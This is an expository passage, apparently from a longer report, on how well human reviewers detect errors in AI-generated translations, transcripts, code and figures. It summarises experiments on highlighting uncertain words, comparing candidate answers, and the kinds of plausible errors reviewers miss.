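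In one condition, the translators had no help. In another, the software highlighted likely errors found by xCOMET, a model that evaluates translations. For the other two, xTower, the language model that had produced the original translations, wrote corrected versions, and the software highlighted the phrases xTower had changed. In one of these conditions the translators saw only the highlights, and in the other they could also point at a highlight to see xTower's replacement and click to accept it.

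Neither speed nor the quality of the finished texts differed significantly between the conditions. Productivity was almost the same on average, with large differences between individuals. A single experienced translator rated the quality, and a sample of eight people could show only large effects.

The researchers had also planted two serious errors in each text, such as a changed negation or an important omission. The translators fixed many more of these errors when the software highlighted them.

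| Condition | Planted errors fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 20 of 32 | 62.5% |
| Highlights from xCOMET | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| Highlights from xTower's changes | 29 of 32 | 90.6% |
| Highlights and replacements from xTower | 27 of 32 | 84.4% |

The counts printed in the paper don't match its percentages, so the counts here are calculated from the percentages and the design, in which eight translators each saw four planted errors in every condition. The two-error gap between highlights alone and highlights with replacements could easily be due to chance, so the experiment provides no evidence that the replacements helped translators fix more of these errors.

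It also overstates what the tools would achieve by themselves. xCOMET found only 11 of the 16 planted errors and xTower only 10, so the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. If translators fixed unmarked errors at the unaided rate of 62.5%, they would fix about 82% of all the planted errors with xCOMET's own highlights, 80% with xTower's, and 76% with xTower's highlights and replacements. The real figures could be lower, because translators who rely on the highlights may read the unmarked text less carefully.

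The translators' impressions differed from these results. Seven of the eight said the replacements helped them detect errors, while five said the highlights alone made no difference. Six thought the replacements made them faster, although on average they were no faster. A team that chose its tools by asking users would probably choose the replacements, but it would need a test with known errors to find out whether they improved detection.

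Translators accepted 49% of the replacements on average, with individual rates from 27% to 77%. Many of the replacements they rejected were not wrong. For example, xTower suggested replacing "ontdekken" with "erachter komen" in a sentence about finding out whether a flight is on a Boeing, though both can mean "find out". Such suggestions encourage the unnecessary edits that Koponen and Salmi observed among translation students. They also seemed to make mistaken highlights less annoying, because the translators could treat them as matters of taste.

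Since xTower wrote both the translation and the replacements, it could have misread a sentence the same way twice and left the error unmarked. The planted errors can't show how often this happens, because people inserted them. Measuring it would require errors the model made itself.

### Disagreement as a warning

Even when the reviewer can't use any of the alternatives, a difference between them can reveal an error. For *Perfection Not Required?* (2021), Weisz and colleagues interviewed software engineers and showed them a code translation with alternatives for the parts where the model had low confidence. Two engineers found a logical error because they looked at the alternatives. One of them noticed that two versions stored different values in a list, went back to the code and worked out which was right. The alternatives also helped the engineers understand why some parts were marked as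 low-confidence, which had puzzled them at first.

*One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested the effect of disagreement on 252 people. Participants read one, two or three AI-written passages about which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Some passages gave the right answer, the United Kingdom, and others said Germany. The researchers had edited each passage so that its supporting details fitted its answer. Participants then answered three questions about the content and rated the AI's ability.

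People who read conflicting passages rated the AI as less capable and scored higher on the questions. Both effects were stronger with two passages than with three. Lee and colleagues also analysed the results for different levels of AI accuracy and found that a third passage hurt comprehension. This suggests that two answers are a better default than three, but everyone in the experiment read about the same question, and the passages came from a 2023 version of ChatGPT. Better comprehension also doesn't guarantee that readers will catch errors. A reader who sees Germany in one passage and the United Kingdom in another knows that at least one is wrong, but still has to find out which.

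Most differences are less informative than that. Before the experiment, Lee and colleagues compared 60 pairs of ChatGPT answers to the same or related questions and found that the most common difference was the same content in different words. A reviewer who treats every difference as a warning will therefore raise many false alarms. Software that compares answers needs to distinguish changes in fact from changes in wording, which is easier with a date or a dosage than with an argument.

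### When agreement misleads

People often take agreement between several answers as evidence that the answers are right. This evidence is weaker the more often the candidates make the same mistake. The next table uses the earlier three candidates, each right 70% of the time, and assumes that when several are wrong, they give the same wrong answer, as they must on a yes-or-no question.

| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
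|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 37% of cases | 82% of cases |
| Answer is right when all three agree | 93% | 71% |
| Errors in the first candidate that disagreement reveals | 91% | 20% |
| Correct first candidates that disagreement puts in doubt | 51% | 17% |

When the candidates' errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that an answer is right from 70% to 93%. With the shared errors, agreement raises it only to 71%, even though the candidates agree more than twice as often. A reviewer who saw them agree so often might well trust them more, although they agree partly because they make the same mistakes. Disagreement is also a poor warning in this case, since it reveals only one in five of the first candidate's errors.

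Agreement between candidates is more useful to the reviewer when the question is open. There are many ways to get a date or a calculation wrong, so candidates that make unrelated mistakes will rarely produce the same wrong answer. Agreement on the exact figure is therefore strong evidence that it is correct, unless something has led the candidates to the same mistake.

For this reason, asking the same system again is a weak check. When participants in the study by Suhm and colleagues repeated misrecognised words to the speech recogniser, it got only 35% of them right, partly because people tend to over-pronounce words when they repeat them. A second correction by the same method was less accurate than the first. Spelling the words aloud worked 82% of the time, but this used a different recogniser, which had different weaknesses and also received different input.

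Different models can still agree on a falsehood if they get it from the same source. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested debates in which three AI agents discuss a question before settling on an answer. When agents based on GLM-4.7-Flash debated 114 questions from an ethics set, accuracy was about 88% without extra information. It fell to 72% when one agent received a false claim and to 55% when all three did. Giving all three a relevant true passage left accuracy unchanged, so the extra reading alone did not cause the drop.

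Three assistants that consult the same outdated web page can mislead a reviewer in the same way. The agents in these debates could also influence each other, which may be why a false fact given to just one of them did so much damage. An organisation that wants to use agreement as evidence should therefore collect each model's answer before it sees the others, and check whether the answers rely on the same source.

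The team can also measure shared errors directly by collecting outputs it knows are wrong, generating a second candidate for each, and counting how many of the second candidates are right, how many repeat the first error and how many contain a new one. If 100 wrong outputs produce 15 right candidates, 75 repeated errors and 10 new ones, comparing the two candidates can reveal at most 25 of the 100 errors, and the second candidate supplies the right answer for only 15. The team should run the same comparison on outputs that are right, to see how many false alarms the differences would cause.

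## Marking the parts most likely to be wrong

A system can also show the reviewer a single draft and mark the words most likely to be wrong. These confidence marks can help the reviewer catch errors they would otherwise miss, but can also lead them to skim everything else. Whether the marks help overall depends largely on how many of the errors they cover and how carefully the reviewer reads the unmarked text.

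### Where the marks come from

The easiest way to mark likely errors is to use probabilities from the model that wrote the draft. A language model builds text from tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. Software can mark every token whose probability fell below a chosen threshold. In an experiment in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), the researchers coloured measurements in GPT-3's answers red if their probability was 50% or less. They used GPT-3 because they could not get these probabilities from the newer GPT-3.5, so the method depends on whether the model's provider makes them available.

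A low probability doesn't always point to an error. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of naming a new variable in a program. Many names would do, so each has a low probability even though none is wrong. Models can also give a high probability to a fluent but false statement.

Another method measures variation across repeated runs. *QE4PE* (Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) ran a translation model ten times with different parts of its network randomly switched off, and marked the words whose probability varied most. These marks matched professional translators' edits much better than plain probabilities did. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.23 for Italian and 0.31 for Dutch, while plain probabilities scored about 0.1 for both. But *SpanUQ* (2026) warns that methods based on consistency show the least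 uncertainty when a model makes the same false claim every time. Generating several candidates with one model has the same weakness.

A separate model can also learn to find errors. xCOMET, which van Tellingen and colleagues used for their highlights, learned from translations in which people had marked the errors. It doesn't need the translation model's probabilities, so it can check text from any system. In Sarti and colleagues' comparison, it scored 0.16 for Italian and 0.19 for Dutch, which was no better than using the translation model's own variation.

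Finally, a model can predict which words people will change. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest training such a model on records of programmers' edits. It would not flag unusual but harmless variable names, because programmers tend to leave them alone. It would also miss any error that programmers tend to overlook.

### Precision and recall

The precision of a set of marks is the share of marked words that are wrong. Recall, or coverage, is the share of wrong words that are marked. If a 1,000-word transcript contains 80 wrong words, and the software marks 80 words of which 40 are wrong, both precision and recall are 50%. The reviewer then has to dismiss 40 false marks and find 40 unmarked errors.

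Current speech recognisers perform at about this level. Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) ran nine automatic speech recognition (ASR) systems on 90 three-minute English recordings in *Evaluating ASR Confidence Scores for Automated Error Detection in User-Assisted Correction Interfaces*, a separate study from their captioning experiment. The systems' confidence scores detected errors with precision of 41% to 55% and recall of 36% to 64%.

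| Recogniser | Word error rate | Precision of marks | Recall of marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speechmatics | 5% | 49% | 50% |
| AssemblyAI | 6% | 46% | 36% |
| Whisper | 8% | 48% | 54% |
| Rev AI | 8% | 49% | 64% |
| Deepgram | 12% | 55% | 59% |
| IBM | 15% | 52% | 60% |
| Google | 24% | 41% | 50% |

The more accurate recognisers were not better at marking their own errors. IBM's recogniser made three times as many errors as Speechmatics but marked a larger share of them.

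These figures are also optimistic. Kuhn and colleagues chose the best threshold for each transcript by comparing it with the correct text, which a reviewer doesn't have. They also left out 7,489 missing words, because a recogniser gives confidence scores only to the words it writes. Omissions are a problem for marking in general, because the missing text isn't there to underline.

Raising the threshold marks more words, which improves recall but usually lowers precision. Precision also falls as drafts improve, because when errors are rare, a smaller share of the marked words are wrong. The same is true of the errors reviewers flag themselves.

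### The cost to unmarked errors

Suppose, for illustration, that a reviewer finds 60% of errors without marks. With marks, the reviewer finds 80% of the marked errors but only 40% of the unmarked ones, because they read the unmarked text less carefully. If the marks cover 60 of 100 errors, the reviewer finds 48 of those and 16 of the other 40, or 64 in total. If the marks cover only 40, the reviewer finds 32 of those and 24 of the other 60, or 56 in total, which is fewer than the 60 they would find without marks.

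More generally, let *b* be the detection rate without marks, *m* the rate for marked errors and *u* the rate for unmarked errors when marks are present. Marks increase the number of errors found when their coverage is higher than

(*b* − *u*) / (*m* − *u*)

With the illustrative numbers, this break-even coverage is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 50%. It falls to 20% if the reviewer keeps reading the unmarked text carefully and still finds 55% of the errors there, as the last column of the next table assumes.

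| Errors covered by marks | Found per 100 if *u* is 40% | Found per 100 if *u* is 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 48 | 60 |
| 40% | 56 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 67.5 |
| 60% | 64 | 70 |
| 80% | 72 | 75 |

At 40% coverage, a reviewer who keeps paying attention to the unmarked text finds nine more errors per 100 than one who doesn't. Without that attention, raising coverage from 40% to 60% helps the reviewer find eight more.

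*On the Benefits of Confidence Visualization in Speech Recognition* (Vertanen and Kristensson, 2008) gave the first clear account of this trade-off. Sixteen people dictated short paragraphs to a speech recogniser and then clicked on every error they could find in the transcript. The software corrected each error as soon as they clicked on it, so the experiment measured detection separately from repair. For half the paragraphs, the software underlined doubtful words in red, with a stronger red for lower confidence. It could also underline a gap where a word might be missing, because this recogniser estimated the chance that it had left something out.

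| Share of errors found | No underlining | With underlining |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with low confidence, which the software visibly underlined | 81% | 92% |
| Errors with high confidence, which it did not | 82% | 71% |
| All errors | 81% | 84% |

The improvement for underlined errors was statistically significant. The fall for errors that were not underlined was just as large but not significant (*p* = 0.085), so it could be due to chance. Vertanen and Kristensson think it plausible that people trusted the underlining and stopped checking the other words.

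An overall detection rate of 84% implies that the software underlined about 62% of the errors, since 0.62 × 92 + 0.38 × 71 is 84. Detection rose by 11 percentage points for underlined errors and fell by 11 for the rest, so underlining must cover more than about 50% of errors to improve detection overall. Coverage of 62% should raise detection by only two or three points, which is roughly what happened, and 16 people are too few to establish such a small gain. Underlining did not save time either, as people took 9.7 seconds per paragraph with it and 9.0 without, a difference that was not significant.

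### Marks under time pressure

Kuhn and colleagues also tested marks with 36 people, who corrected three German transcripts while the audio played and could not pause or replay it. Whisper had produced the transcripts, with word error rates of about 6%. Each participant worked once without marks, once with marks on about 4% of the words, and once with marks on 13% to 21%.

On average, corrections reduced the word error rate by 47% without marks, 48% with the moderate number of marks and 45% with the large number. These differences were not significant. The moderate number of marks did affect which errors people corrected. The odds that they changed an error were 2.6 times as high if it was marked. With the large number, marks and changes were not significantly associated.

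Simple arithmetic suggests why. A 1,000-word transcript with a 6% error rate has about 60 errors. If the software marks 130 to 210 words, at least half of the marked words must be correct, even if the marks cover every error. If it marks only 40 words and half of them are errors, it catches a third of the errors, well below the illustrative break-even. Of the 16 participants who commented on the marks, ten found them irritating and seven said they came to ignore them.

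The participants had to keep up with the audio, so a reviewer with more time might use the same marks differently. Kuhn and colleagues expect the marks would not help unhurried reviewers either, but they did not test this.

People who can't look at a screen need another kind of warning. In *Using Confidence Scores to Improve Eyes-free Detection of Speech Recognition Errors* (Nowrin and Vertanen, 2025), 48 people dictated sentences, listened to a synthetic voice read back the speech recogniser's transcript, and said whether it matched what they had dictated. The researchers compared four ways of playing the audio.

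| Playback | Correct answers | Average time to listen and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 80% | 4.5 s |
| Always slow | 76% | 5.4 s |
| Slow only when confidence was low | 85% | 4.9 s |
| Normal speed, with a beep first when confidence was low | 79% | 5.4 s |

Slowing only the doubtful sentences gave 12% more correct answers than slowing everything (85% against 76%). The gain over normal speed, which matters more to a designer, was five percentage points and not significant. The scores count both errors caught and correct sentences accepted, so they are not detection rates.

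In a pilot study, these warnings flagged 85% of the sentences that contained an error and 25% of those that did not, at the chosen threshold. Flagging a sentence is easier than flagging the wrong word, but it leaves the listener to find the word. Across all four versions, participants located 49% of the errors, and only 2% of the extra words that the recogniser had inserted. The beep gave the same warning as the slower speech but no extra time to listen, which may be why it didn't help.

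### Professional translators

*QE4PE* tested marks in conditions closer to ordinary professional work, with 42 professional translators working from English into Italian or Dutch. Six edited the machine translations beforehand so that the researchers could create marks from their changes. Then 24 did the main editing task, and 12 assessed the results.

The 24 editors worked on the same social media posts and medical abstracts, about 6,800 words in all, under one of four conditions:

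- no marks
- marks on text that at least two of three earlier translators had changed
- marks from xCOMET
- marks from the translation model's variation across ten runs

Sarti and colleagues first timed the editors on a short task, then assigned one fast, one average and one slow editor to each condition for each language. The marks based on earlier translators' changes were a best case, since no real tool could have this information before editing starts.

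No type of mark made editors consistently faster. Speed depended more on the individual editor than on the type of marks, and it also varied with the subject of the text. Two thirds of the editors who had marks worked more slowly on medical texts than they did later without marks, and some took twice as long. On social media posts, two thirds were faster with marks. Sarti and colleagues suggest that editors may spend a long time checking the terminology when a medical term is marked, but quickly fix a marked awkward phrase in a post.

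The marks had opposite effects on how much text the two groups changed. Italian editors with marks changed more than twice as much text as those without, while Dutch editors with marks changed about a third less than those without.

The assessors counted the errors in a random sample of 148 passages to see whether the finished texts were better. The table shows major and minor errors combined, averaged over the three editors in each group.

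| Errors remaining | Italian | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation before editing | 150 | 134 |
| Edited with no marks | 98 | 101 |
| Edited with marks from earlier translators' changes | 44 | 120 |
| Edited with marks from xCOMET | 99 | 134 |
| Edited with marks from the model's variation | 119 | 84 |

The best-case marks more than halved the remaining errors in Italian but did not help in Dutch. Neither automatic method helped in both languages. With only three editors in each group, one careful or careless editor could change the group's average considerably.

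The results for serious errors were more consistent. The researchers had planted 13 of these in the translations, such as a missing negation or a wrong number. Editors without marks fixed 44% of them (about 34 out of 78 chances), compared with 60% to 63% (about 47 to 49 out of 78) in the three groups with marks.

Coverage alone can't explain this result. The marks based on the model's variation covered every planted error in both languages, yet editors fixed only 60% of them. xCOMET's marks covered 62%, and editors fixed the same share. One planted error reversed the meaning of "No significant differences were found". Both automatic methods marked it in both languages, but only two of six editors fixed it with one method and three of six with the other. Three of the six editors who had no marks also fixed it.

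The perfect coverage is also unlikely to carry over to real errors. People wrote the planted errors into the text, and the translation model may well have assigned those words lower probabilities than it would assign to its own mistakes.

Most editors said the marks had not influenced their editing or helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. Several found the marks distracting, and some said they had stopped relying on them because some errors were left unmarked. Even among the editors with the best-case marks, only one said the marks made the work faster and easier. Editors notice each false mark, but they may not notice when the marks help them catch one more serious error among hundreds of routine decisions.

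Disagreement among professional translators also limits how accurate marks can seem, because some of what one translator marks will look fine to another. The earlier translators' individual changes scored only 0.53 to 0.55 against the consensus of their own group of three, on the same scale where the automatic methods scored between 0.16 and 0.31.

### Separating useful marks from prompting

When editors often change marked text, the marks may coincide with real problems or may themselves be prompting the changes. To separate these explanations, Sarti and colleagues took the marks from one condition and laid them over the same passages as edited by people who had never seen the marks. They then counted how often those editors' changes, which the marks could not have prompted, fell inside the marked text.

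The next table gives the share of characters that editors changed. The figures for unmarked text are the published rates for marked text divided by the published ratios of marked to unmarked rates.

| | Marked text, marks visible | Marked text, marks hidden | Unmarked text, marks visible | Unmarked text, marks hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, earlier translators' changes | 37% | 18% | 8% | 3% |
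| Italian, xCOMET | 28% | 14% | 14% | 4% |
| Italian, model's variation | 25% | 11% | 11% | 4% |
| Dutch, earlier translators' changes | 26% | 28% | 6% | 11% |
| Dutch, xCOMET | 24% | 28% | 7% | 12% |
| Dutch, model's variation | 20% | 22% | 8% | 12% |

Editors who were not shown the marks were still 1.8 to 6 times as likely to change marked text as unmarked text. For randomly placed marks, the ratio was about 1.2. All three methods therefore marked text that professionals tend to change anyway.

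Making the marks visible had different effects in the two languages. Italian editors who could see the marks changed marked text about twice as often as those who couldn't, and unmarked text two to four times as often. The marks seem to have prompted the extra changes to marked text, but they can't have directly prompted changes elsewhere. They may have made editors more suspicious of the whole translation, or the three Italian editors without marks may have preferred to change little. Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural differences could play a part, though groups of three are too small to separate culture from personal habits.

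Dutch editors changed marked text about as often whether or not they could see the marks, but changed unmarked text only about half to two thirds as often when marks were visible. We would expect this from the trade-off if people read unmarked text less carefully, but it would also happen if the marks reassured editors and spared them unnecessary changes. The error counts don't show which explanation is right, because Dutch editors with marks left more errors than the unaided group in two conditions and fewer in the third.

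Projection also gives a fairer estimate of coverage. The automatic marks contained 24% to 37% of the changes that unaided editors made, and the best-case marks contained 40% in Dutch and 55% in Italian. These figures measure agreement with editors' changes, which include matters of taste and leave out errors that everyone missed. To measure coverage of actual errors, a team needs a text in which it already knows where the errors are.

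### Code

Vasconcelos and colleagues compared marks based on word probabilities with marks based on predicted edits. Thirty programmers each had up to ten minutes to correct code for each of three short tasks, one with each type of mark and one with no marks. OpenAI's Codex wrote the code in 2022, so its mistakes, such as using keywords that don't exist in Python, are those of an earlier generation of models, but the comparison between types of mark is still useful.

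To predict edits, the researchers had other programmers correct the same code and marked any token that at least four out of six had changed. They set the probability threshold so that both methods marked almost the same amount of code, 203 characters and 205, and the amount marked could not explain a difference in results.

| | No marks | Low-probability marks | Predicted-edit marks |
|---|---|---|---|
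| Average time | 9.3 min | 9.6 min | 8.6 min |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |

Programmers were significantly faster with predicted-edit marks than with low-probability marks. They were also faster than with no marks, but that difference was only marginally significant. The number of tests passed did not differ significantly. In two of the three conditions, 70% of programmers ran out of time, so the time limit probably hid part of the difference in speed.

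The low-probability marks often fell on harmless code, such as the word that begins a function or a comment introducing the solution. One participant called them "noise". Vasconcelos and colleagues compared how often programmers changed these tokens with and without the marks visible. They changed 23% without marks and 26% with them, so the marks made little difference. For tokens marked as likely to be edited, the rate was 47% without marks and 65% with them. Programmers were more willing to act on marks that pointed to plausible errors.

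This was a best case for predicted edits, because the predictions came from people who had already corrected the same code. A practical tool would have to predict edits to code nobody has seen before.

Predicted edits can also reproduce other people's oversights. In one task, the only mark was on an extra zero. Deleting the zero made the program pass the tests, but the program still failed in a case the tests did not cover. Three of the nine programmers with this mark submitted the faulty version, a rate similar to the other groups'. Those three took 6.8 minutes on average, compared with 7.5 for the programmers who made the same mistake without marks. The sample is too small to show that the mark made anyone stop checking early.

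### Answers from language models

More recent work studies answers that people have to accept or reject, rather than drafts that they repair. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty information about single tokens, the relations stated in an answer, and the whole answer. Marks on tokens made people agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at detecting errors. People may have taken a few doubtful words as a sign that the rest was reliable, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

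Information about relations had a different drawback. People who received it clicked on fewer links, ran fewer web searches, and said they relied more on the AI, including its uncertainty information. They did not agree with the AI more often, and they were less confident in their final answers, as were people who received a score for the whole answer. Lower confidence is useful only if it leads people to check the answers that are wrong, and information about relations led to less outside checking.

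Highlights that show supporting evidence can mislead people too. *HoT* (2025) describes a method in which a language model highlights facts in the question and the places in its answer that rely on them. These highlights may persuade readers to accept a wrong answer because it looks well supported. As a possible remedy, the researchers had a second model, Gemini-3-Flash, rate its confidence in each highlight as low, medium or high. Low ratings were more than twice as common in wrong answers as in right ones, but they made up only 13.8% of the ratings in wrong answers. Most highlights in wrong answers would therefore carry no strong warning. The researchers did not test whether the ratings helped readers.

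### What marks need before they help

Marks help reviewers find more errors overall only if they cover more than a break-even share of the errors, which depends on who the reviewers are. A team can estimate this share by giving the people who will use the marks drafts with known errors, some drafts with marks and some without. Suppose reviewers find 70% of the errors in drafts without marks. In drafts with marks, they find 85% of the marked errors and 65% of the unmarked ones. The break-even share is then (70 − 65) / (85 − 65), or 25%. If the marks cover half of the errors, reviewers will find 75% of all errors.

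Marks also need to cover errors that reviewers would otherwise miss. Suppose a reviewer finds 60 of 100 errors unaided. Marking those same 60 can't increase the number found unless the marks also make the reviewer look harder at the rest. Marking 30 of the 40 missed errors covers only half as many, but if the reviewer catches 24 of them, the total rises to 69 even if the reviewer reads less carefully and finds only 45 of the original 60. Software that marks misspelled names can have high coverage and still be of little use to a reviewer who already notices every misspelled name.

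False marks have to be rare enough for reviewers to keep paying attention. The right number of marks depends on how many errors the draft contains. Marking 4% of the words may be reasonable when 6% are wrong, but when only 0.5% are wrong, at least seven out of eight marks will be false. As drafts improve, the marking software has to become more selective, or reviewers will learn to ignore it.

The interface also must not suggest that someone has checked the unmarked text. *SpanUQ* recommends telling users that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness. Kuhn and colleagues gave their participants a similar warning but had no comparison group without it, so the experiment doesn't show whether the warning kept people reading carefully. A designer could also show the marks only after the reviewer has read the draft once. This would keep the marks from influencing the first reading, but the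 second look would take more time, and none of these experiments tested this approach.

Microsoft's design guidance, *Visual uncertainty highlighting*, presents marking the text that people are predicted to edit as a way to reduce overreliance on AI. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises testing them with a system's actual users. Those tests have to count the errors that remain after review, separately for marked and unmarked text.

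## Which wrong answers get past reviewers

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. They usually notice a misspelled name but may miss a wrong figure in the right format. The detection rate therefore depends on the errors in the drafts as well as on the reviewer, and a reviewer who catches nearly every typing error may still miss most of the serious errors.

### What makes a wrong answer plausible

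The wrong sentence in the earlier asthma transcript is hard to catch for several reasons. It is fluent, it differs from the doctor's by one word, it looks like many others in medical notes, and nothing on the page contradicts it.

Errors are harder to notice in fluent text because readers treat awkward wording as a sign of trouble. When older translation systems got the meaning of a sentence wrong, they tended to break its grammar too, which often warned readers of the mistake. Language models write fluently whether or not the content is right, and training them on people's approval can make their wrong answers even more convincing.

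A rough check also misses wrong answers that are close to the truth. If the correct emissions figure is 533 tonnes, a reviewer who expects about 500 will question 5,330 but probably not 553. Similarly, a reviewer who checks only that a reference has an author, a year and a journal may accept an invented one.

Other errors stay hidden no matter how carefully the reviewer reads the output, because the evidence against them is in a source document, the rules of the task or expert knowledge. Omissions are an extreme case because there is nothing on the page to object to. AI reviewers also have trouble with omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers, and all seven that no AI system caught were omissions.

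### Checking emission figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, compared several kinds of error within one task. They recruited 2,784 people in the United States through an online platform and showed each of them ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. With each table came a claim such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to decide whether it was correct. (Scope 1 covers a company's own emissions, Scope 2 the energy it buys and Scope 3 its other indirect emissions.)

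The researchers wrote these values by hand rather than generating them with an AI. They based the wrong ones on the kinds of mistake that language models had made in earlier work, and experts had already established the right answers. Only the last seven tables counted towards the results, four with a wrong value and three with a right one.

| Suggested value | Participants who judged it correctly |
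|---|---|
| Wrong: a typing error, such as a confused digit | 82% |
| Wrong: taken from another year or scope in the table | about 77% |
| Wrong: breaks the definitions for the task | 31% |
| Right, but only an expert would know it | 21% |

Values taken from the wrong cell were only slightly harder to catch than typing errors. Participants could catch a typing error by looking for the value in the table and not finding it, but for a value from the wrong cell they also had to check the row and column. Values that broke the definitions were much harder to catch. The definitions required, for example, that a figure cover the whole company and be an absolute amount, not a percentage. Every screen showed these rules below the table, but participants still had to apply them.

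The last row shows that missing knowledge also causes reviewers to reject correct answers. Companies can calculate emissions from purchased electricity in two accepted ways, one based on the local grid and one on the company's own supply contracts. Participants needed to understand this difference to see that one suggested value was correct, and 79% rejected the value.

Beck and colleagues scored only seven tables, so each of these percentages rests on very few examples, and part of the gap may come from the particular tables. They also had no group that read the tables without suggestions. Some participants might have made the same mistakes about definitions on their own, so the 31% doesn't measure how far the suggestion misled them. The experiment also can't isolate any effect of the words "according to the AI".

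Participants spent about as long on tables with wrong values (54 seconds on average) as on tables with right ones (55 seconds). The average was also the same whether they answered correctly or not. A manager therefore couldn't have used the time spent on each table to find the missed errors.

These differences matter more as systems improve. Suppose a system makes 100 errors in a batch of reports, and a better one makes 30 because it has mostly stopped making the easy mistakes. The next table applies the detection rates from the experiment to both.

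| | First system: errors | Missed | Better system: errors | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | 60 | 10.8 | 10 | 1.8 |
| Wrong cell | 30 | 6.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| Breach of definitions | 10 | 6.9 | 10 | 6.9 |
| Total | 100 | 24.6 | 30 | 11.0 |

Errors fall by 70%, but errors that reach the finished reports fall by only 55%. The overall detection rate drops from 75% to 63%, even though the reviewers are as good as before.

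### When flagging an error takes extra work

All participants had to mark wrong values as incorrect, and half also had to type the correct value. Those who had to type flagged fewer values, so they missed more wrong ones but also rejected fewer right ones. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66% (*p* = 0.028). In a regression that controlled for attitudes, demographics and time spent, this group made fewer corrections and raised fewer false alarms, but there was no difference in accuracy.

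In their abstract, Beck and colleagues write that the requirement "reduced human engagement and increased the tendency to accept incorrect suggestions", which would lead most readers to expect lower accuracy. They call it a weak tendency in the results, however. In the abstract of the journal version, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) omit the phrase about engagement but still report the extra misses without mentioning the fall in false alarms.

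The result looks mostly like a change of criterion, with people objecting less readily when objecting takes more work. The next table illustrates this with invented rates.

| | Flag only | Flag and type |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 68% | 64% |
| False alarm rate | 34% | 30% |
| Sensitivity (*d′*) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Accuracy when four of seven values are wrong | 67.1% | 66.6% |
| Misses per 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | 16 | 18 |
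| False alarms per 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | 323 | 285 |

Accuracy hardly changes, because the extra misses and the avoided false alarms nearly cancel out. In the batch of 1,000, the extra work results in two more misses and 38 fewer false alarms. That is worse if a miss means a wrong dose, but possibly better if each false alarm sends an expert back to the source for an hour.

A change of criterion alone would have lowered accuracy slightly in this example, so it doesn't explain why raw accuracy rose by two points in the experiment. Perhaps some people looked for a better value to type, couldn't find one and withdrew a mistaken objection. But the regression showed no difference in accuracy, so the rise may not be real.

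Beck and colleagues suggest that one group of people could judge the outputs and another could correct the ones the first group flags. Flagging an output would then take no more work than accepting it. They did not test this arrangement, and ten tables may be too few to show how people respond to the extra typing over a full working day.

### Attitudes, first impressions and pay

A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants had answered six questions about their attitudes to AI and automation. The more sceptical half caught more errors than those with a favourable view. They also rejected more correct values, but their overall accuracy was higher. Attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

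More than half of the scored values were wrong, which favoured the sceptics. Where errors are rare, their extra false alarms could make them less accurate than their colleagues. Their advantage in missing fewer errors is more likely to hold in other settings. But the researchers measured attitudes and did not change them, so a manager can't conclude that making reviewers more sceptical would have the same effect. Participants who had not taken the survey performed much like the more favourable half of those who had.

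Half of the participants first saw three right values and the other half three wrong ones, but this had no clear effect on how well they did on the next seven. In the transcription experiment, by contrast, people who had seen good drafts were slower to give up on bad ones. Three tables may be too few to form a lasting impression, and early errors can only damage people's trust if they notice them.

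A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference either. Half the participants could win £0.75 on top of their £1.95 payment if they finished among the most accurate 10%. The bonus may have been too small or seemed out of reach. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the difficulty of the task held them back. Trying harder does little to help someone who doesn't know which way of counting emissions applies.

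### How large an error has to be

A rating, unlike an emission figure, can be wrong by a little or a lot, so ratings can be used to test how closeness to the truth affects detection. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to score 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. In a second round, the experts saw the scores and reasons given by an AI system, also called EduPanel, rated how much they agreed with each score, and could revise their own.

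Dong and colleagues changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. A planted error counted as caught if the expert rated their agreement with the changed score at 1 or 2 out of 5. Experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and objected to 10% of the scores that were right.

| Size of the planted error | Caught | Sensitivity (*d′*) |
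|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 29% | 0.73 |
| 3 points | 41% | 1.05 |
| 4 points | 55% | 1.41 |
| All | 44% | 1.13 |

The last column is calculated from the pooled rates, with a false alarm rate of 10% throughout. Sensitivity roughly doubles from the smallest errors to the largest. But the experts still missed 45% of four-point errors, where the AI gave the lowest score on a five-point scale instead of the highest, or the reverse. Some of those misses were neutral answers of 3, not clear agreement. The criterion over all planted errors is 0.72, so the experts were about as reluctant to object as the reviewer in the worked example at the start. They caught undeserved praise more often than undeserved criticism (51% compared with 40%).

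AI reviewers also find large errors easier to catch. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every system tested on scientific papers caught more of the blatant planted errors than the subtle ones.

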